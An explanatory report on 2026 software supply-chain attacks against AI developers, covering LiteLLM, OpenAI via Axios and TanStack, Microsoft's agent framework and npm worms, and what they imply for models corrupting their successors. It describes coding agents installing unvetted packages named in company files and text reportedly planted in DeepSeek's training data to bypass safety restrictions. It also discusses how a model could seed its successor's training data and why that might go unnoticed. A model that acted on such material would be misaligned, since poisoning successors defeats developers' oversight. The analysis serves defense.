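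In August, the security company Hudson Rock linked a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the March LiteLLM attack to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). That figure counts organizations whose data was exposed, whether or not the attackers later broke into them.

### What attackers reached at OpenAI

On March 31, attackers published malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. They had taken over a lead maintainer's account on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages. CPO Magazine reports that the malicious versions installed a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Impacted by North Korea-Linked Axios Supply Chain Hack* notes that experts attribute the attack to North Korean hackers.

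One of OpenAI's automated workflows downloaded and ran a malicious version of Axios. The workflow had access to the certificate OpenAI uses to sign its Mac apps, including ChatGPT and the coding agent Codex. With that certificate, an attacker could have made a fake ChatGPT app look genuine. *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the malware probably didn't obtain the certificate, partly because of when the malware ran, but OpenAI replaced the certificate anyway. The company found no evidence that the attackers had accessed user data or altered its software. It traced the problem to a workflow that relied on a movable version label and accepted new packages immediately.

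In May, another attack reached OpenAI through TanStack, a collection of JavaScript libraries. According to SLSA (2026), the attacker proposed a change to the project, and TanStack's automation ran the attacker's code, which planted malicious files in a shared store of downloaded packages. When the genuine release process later used that store, the malicious code read a short-lived publishing token from the computer's memory. Reinhardt reports in *TanStack published its npm supply-chain postmortem* that the attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages in under six minutes.

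Those versions had valid provenance records that listed the correct repository and release process. The records were accurate about where the token came from, but a user who relied on them would have installed the malware.

The malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) says the attackers accessed some internal source code repositories and stole a limited number of credentials. The repositories held signing certificates, so OpenAI had to replace certificates again. It found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or production systems, taken intellectual property or altered OpenAI's software.

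These are OpenAI's own findings, although it hired an outside forensics firm. The company had begun introducing stricter package controls after the Axios incident, but the two devices didn't have them yet. The attack reached devices at a leading AI developer, but there is no public evidence that it affected a model or its training.

The same campaign also compromised the official Python library of another AI developer, Mistral AI, according to LiteLLM (2026). LiteLLM's software was not affected because it contacts Mistral's service directly instead of through that library.

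### The second LiteLLM compromise

After March, LiteLLM strengthened its release process. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists signed images, a private release repository, and a publishing account tied to one laptop in the office. But on October 21, attackers got this process to build, sign, and publish a malicious version, 1.107.0.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), someone at LiteLLM accidentally published the master key to a platform the company used for running AI agents on May 27. Staff noticed quickly and listed the key for cancellation, but nobody cancelled it. On October 10, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and found a GitHub token there. This is LiteLLM's corrected account. Early reports suggested that attackers had found access tokens in the logs of an exposed server.

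LiteLLM had put the token on the platform so that its agents could propose code changes, but the token gave full owner rights over the company's GitHub organization. The attacker used it to steal two more engineers' tokens. A release normally also needed approval from the account tied to the office laptop, but LiteLLM had relaxed this rule that week to publish fixes faster. Any two engineers could now approve a release, so the attacker could approve one with the two stolen tokens.

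The attacker then made the release process fetch its source from "Berri-AI/litellm" instead of the official "BerriAI/litellm". The official source for version 1.107.0 was clean, but the signed package contained malware. From a user's perspective, this looks the most like Thompson's attack of the 2026 incidents, because reading the official source would not have revealed the malware.

Unlike Thompson's victims, LiteLLM's users could have obtained a clean package by rebuilding it from the official source with ordinary tools. The build record for the Docker image also named the lookalike repository, so a careful reader could have spotted the extra hyphen, but TanStack's build record contained no such clue.

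An attack on Microsoft followed on November 17. Help Net Security's *Credential stealer slipped into Microsoft’s official Python agent framework* (2026) reports that someone published two malicious versions of Agent Framework, the company's toolkit for building AI agents. The malware ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used the toolkit. PyPI blocked the first version, but the attacker still had publishing access and uploaded the second. Nobody has yet explained how the attacker got that access. TechRadar's *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked* (2026) estimates about 150 downloads, based on the package's usual traffic.

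### How a worm spreads through publishing accounts

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, programs that spread without further help from their author. When a developer installs an infected npm package, the worm searches the computer for publishing tokens and uses them to release infected versions of other packages the developer's account can publish. Developers who install those versions spread the worm in the same way.

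In August 2026, a worm variant called ChainDrop hit more than 400 npm packages with a combined two billion monthly installs, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, gave a count more than three times as high, so the size of the outbreak was uncertain.

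On October 8, researchers found similar malware in a package from Tensorlake, whose platform runs AI agents in isolated environments. Socket's *TensorLake npm SDK Compromised in ChainDrop Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Attack* (2026) identifies the malicious release as version 0.5.144. Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026) explains that Tensorlake's isolation did not help because the malware ran on the developer's own machine during installation, before any agent started. The malware also looked for configuration files belonging to AI development tools. Cancelling a stolen token, the obvious response, could in some circumstances cause the malware to wipe the victim's home directory.

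How far such a worm spreads depends on how many new accounts it compromises through each stolen one. If the average is 2, one account leads to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, new accounts in the tenth round. If quick removal cuts the average to 0.5, the outbreak soon dies out. To keep spreading, a worm therefore needs a steady supply of working tokens and of people who install the infected packages before anyone removes them.

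The Shai-Hulud worm adds its code to the published package, where anyone can find it by comparing the package with its source. Once the maintainers remove the worm from their machines and revoke the stolen tokens, a rebuild from clean source gives a clean package. Thompson's compiler, by contrast, put its backdoor back every time it was rebuilt, even from clean source.

The two methods could overlap. Some JavaScript tools use an earlier release of themselves to build the next one, as compilers do. A worm in such a tool could try to infect each new version during the build and so meet all three successor conditions. None of the accounts of Shai-Hulud or ChainDrop described here reports such an infection.

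### Coding agents install what they read

Developers now leave many decisions about which packages to install to AI agents. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at an Israeli startup examined 8,265 files that companies had put on their websites to give AI models information about their products. They found that 120 of these files referred to packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. An attacker could register one of these names and wait for agents to follow the instructions in the files.

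The researchers registered a handful of the names themselves and published harmless packages that sent a report when someone ran them. The first report, from a Fortune 500 company, arrived within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started the installation, including Claude, Codex and Hermes, an agent from Nous Research.

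This is direct evidence that agents install unvetted software on corporate networks, but it doesn't show how often they do so. Nobody knows how many agents read the files and declined to install the packages, or how many people would have copied the same commands. Only about 1.5% of the files examined were affected. Still, the attacker in this case doesn't need to break into anything, because the instructions come from a real company's website.

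Agents could therefore bring malicious software into AI development, in addition to the flaws they might write themselves. If an agent working on training code installs a package like Rahaman and colleagues' malicious runtime extension, the package could corrupt a model even if the agent and the training data are sound. Agents' credentials are a related concern, since the attacker in the October LiteLLM incident gained control of the project through a token the company had given its agents.

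### Text planted for a DeepSeek model

The best-known report of real poisoning in a language model concerns R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne write that in 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public GitHub repositories that DeepSeek used for training, and that this reportedly let users bypass the model's safety restrictions. Banerjee and Aarne present this as evidence that such attacks are already happening.

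Laboratory results on poisoned documents make it plausible that text planted in DeepSeek's training data caused the bypass, but the evidence is weak. Banerjee and Aarne rely on an account that Pliny co-wrote, and Pliny is known for getting models to break their rules by other means. A model with web search can also read such a text while answering, without having learned it in training. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the planted text and see whether the bypass still worked, but only DeepSeek could do that with its original data.

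Even if the account is correct, the model did not copy anything into a successor. The planted text could affect later models if developers collected it again, but developers who found it could delete it. A model that wrote similar text into its successor's training data would be much closer to Thompson's attack.

### What exposed the attacks and what limited them

People usually found the malicious releases of 2026 within hours, but a campaign called DevGating lasted longer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *DevGating PyPI Malware Hides Until it Reaches Developers*, it had been running on PyPI since September 25 when the security company Island described it on December 2, 2026. The packages worked as advertised, and their hidden code could be decrypted only in a project that had already loaded another specific package, so a scanner that tested them alone detected nothing suspicious.

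| Malicious release | Time until discovery or removal | Who or what exposed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM, March | About 40 minutes | A crash caused by the malware | LiteLLM, Halborn |
| Axios | 3 hours | The Axios project | CPO Magazine |
| TanStack | 20 minutes | An outside researcher | Reinhardt |
| Tensorlake | About 11 minutes | Security researchers | Mishcon de Reya |
| LiteLLM, October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI | An outside researcher | The Hacker News |
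| Agent Framework | 31 minutes, then about 8 | Three security companies | TechRadar, Help Net Security |
| DevGating | More than two months | A security company | Infosecurity Magazine |

A rule against installing any package less than a day old would have blocked every release in the table except DevGating's. It might not have been enough for Trivy, since Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) warns about images that people downloaded over a period of more than three days. Security companies inspect many new packages as soon as they appear, so they could still catch attacks if everyone waited and there were no early victims to warn the rest. The rule can delay urgent security fixes, so companies need a way to make exceptions.

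Pinning software versions protected LiteLLM's Docker customers in March. A version label alone may not be enough, though, because the Trivy attackers redirected labels that developers already used. Pinning to a hash avoids this problem because a hash identifies the exact code.

Cancelling stolen credentials works only if the company cancels all of them. One missed token led to the malicious Trivy release, and one forgotten key led to the October LiteLLM attack. Companies can reduce the damage by giving each token as few permissions as possible and by running security scans separately from publishing, as LiteLLM planned to do after March.

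Signatures and provenance records stopped neither the TanStack attack nor the October LiteLLM attack. Comparing the package with the official source would have exposed both LiteLLM attacks. After the March attack, LiteLLM made this comparison for 20 earlier releases on PyPI and found that all of them matched the source. But outsiders can't always automate this comparison, as Dietrich and White's failed rebuild of a LiteLLM release showed.

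### No public case of a compromise reproducing itself through AI training

None of these incidents shows a compromise passing from one AI model to the next through training. The attackers mostly wanted credentials, and they got them by publishing malicious packages. The DeepSeek case concerns a model's training, but it involves only one model.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that no model has compromised its successor through training data. Malware that steals credentials has to send them somewhere, and defenders can watch for that traffic. A model that influenced its successor's training data would do so through its normal work, and the result might look like an ordinary flaw in the new model. Few outsiders can examine a leading developer's training data, and a developer that found such a problem might not publish it.

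Chance also played a large part in the known discoveries. Freund noticed a half-second delay, and a bug exposed the March version of LiteLLM. More careful attackers would make fewer such mistakes, so the public record probably overrepresents clumsy attacks.

Suppose, for illustration, that each compromise that spreads through AI training has an independent 20% chance of becoming public. If three had happened, the chance of hearing about none would be 0.8³, or about 51%. If 20 had happened, it would be about 1%. The public record is therefore stronger evidence against many such attacks than against a few.

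Such attacks are also likely to have been rare so far, because an attacker who wants passwords or money can get them in less than an hour with a stolen publishing token. Corrupting a line of models takes much longer and may fail at any generation, so it would mainly appeal to someone who wants lasting influence over the models themselves, such as a government or an insider.
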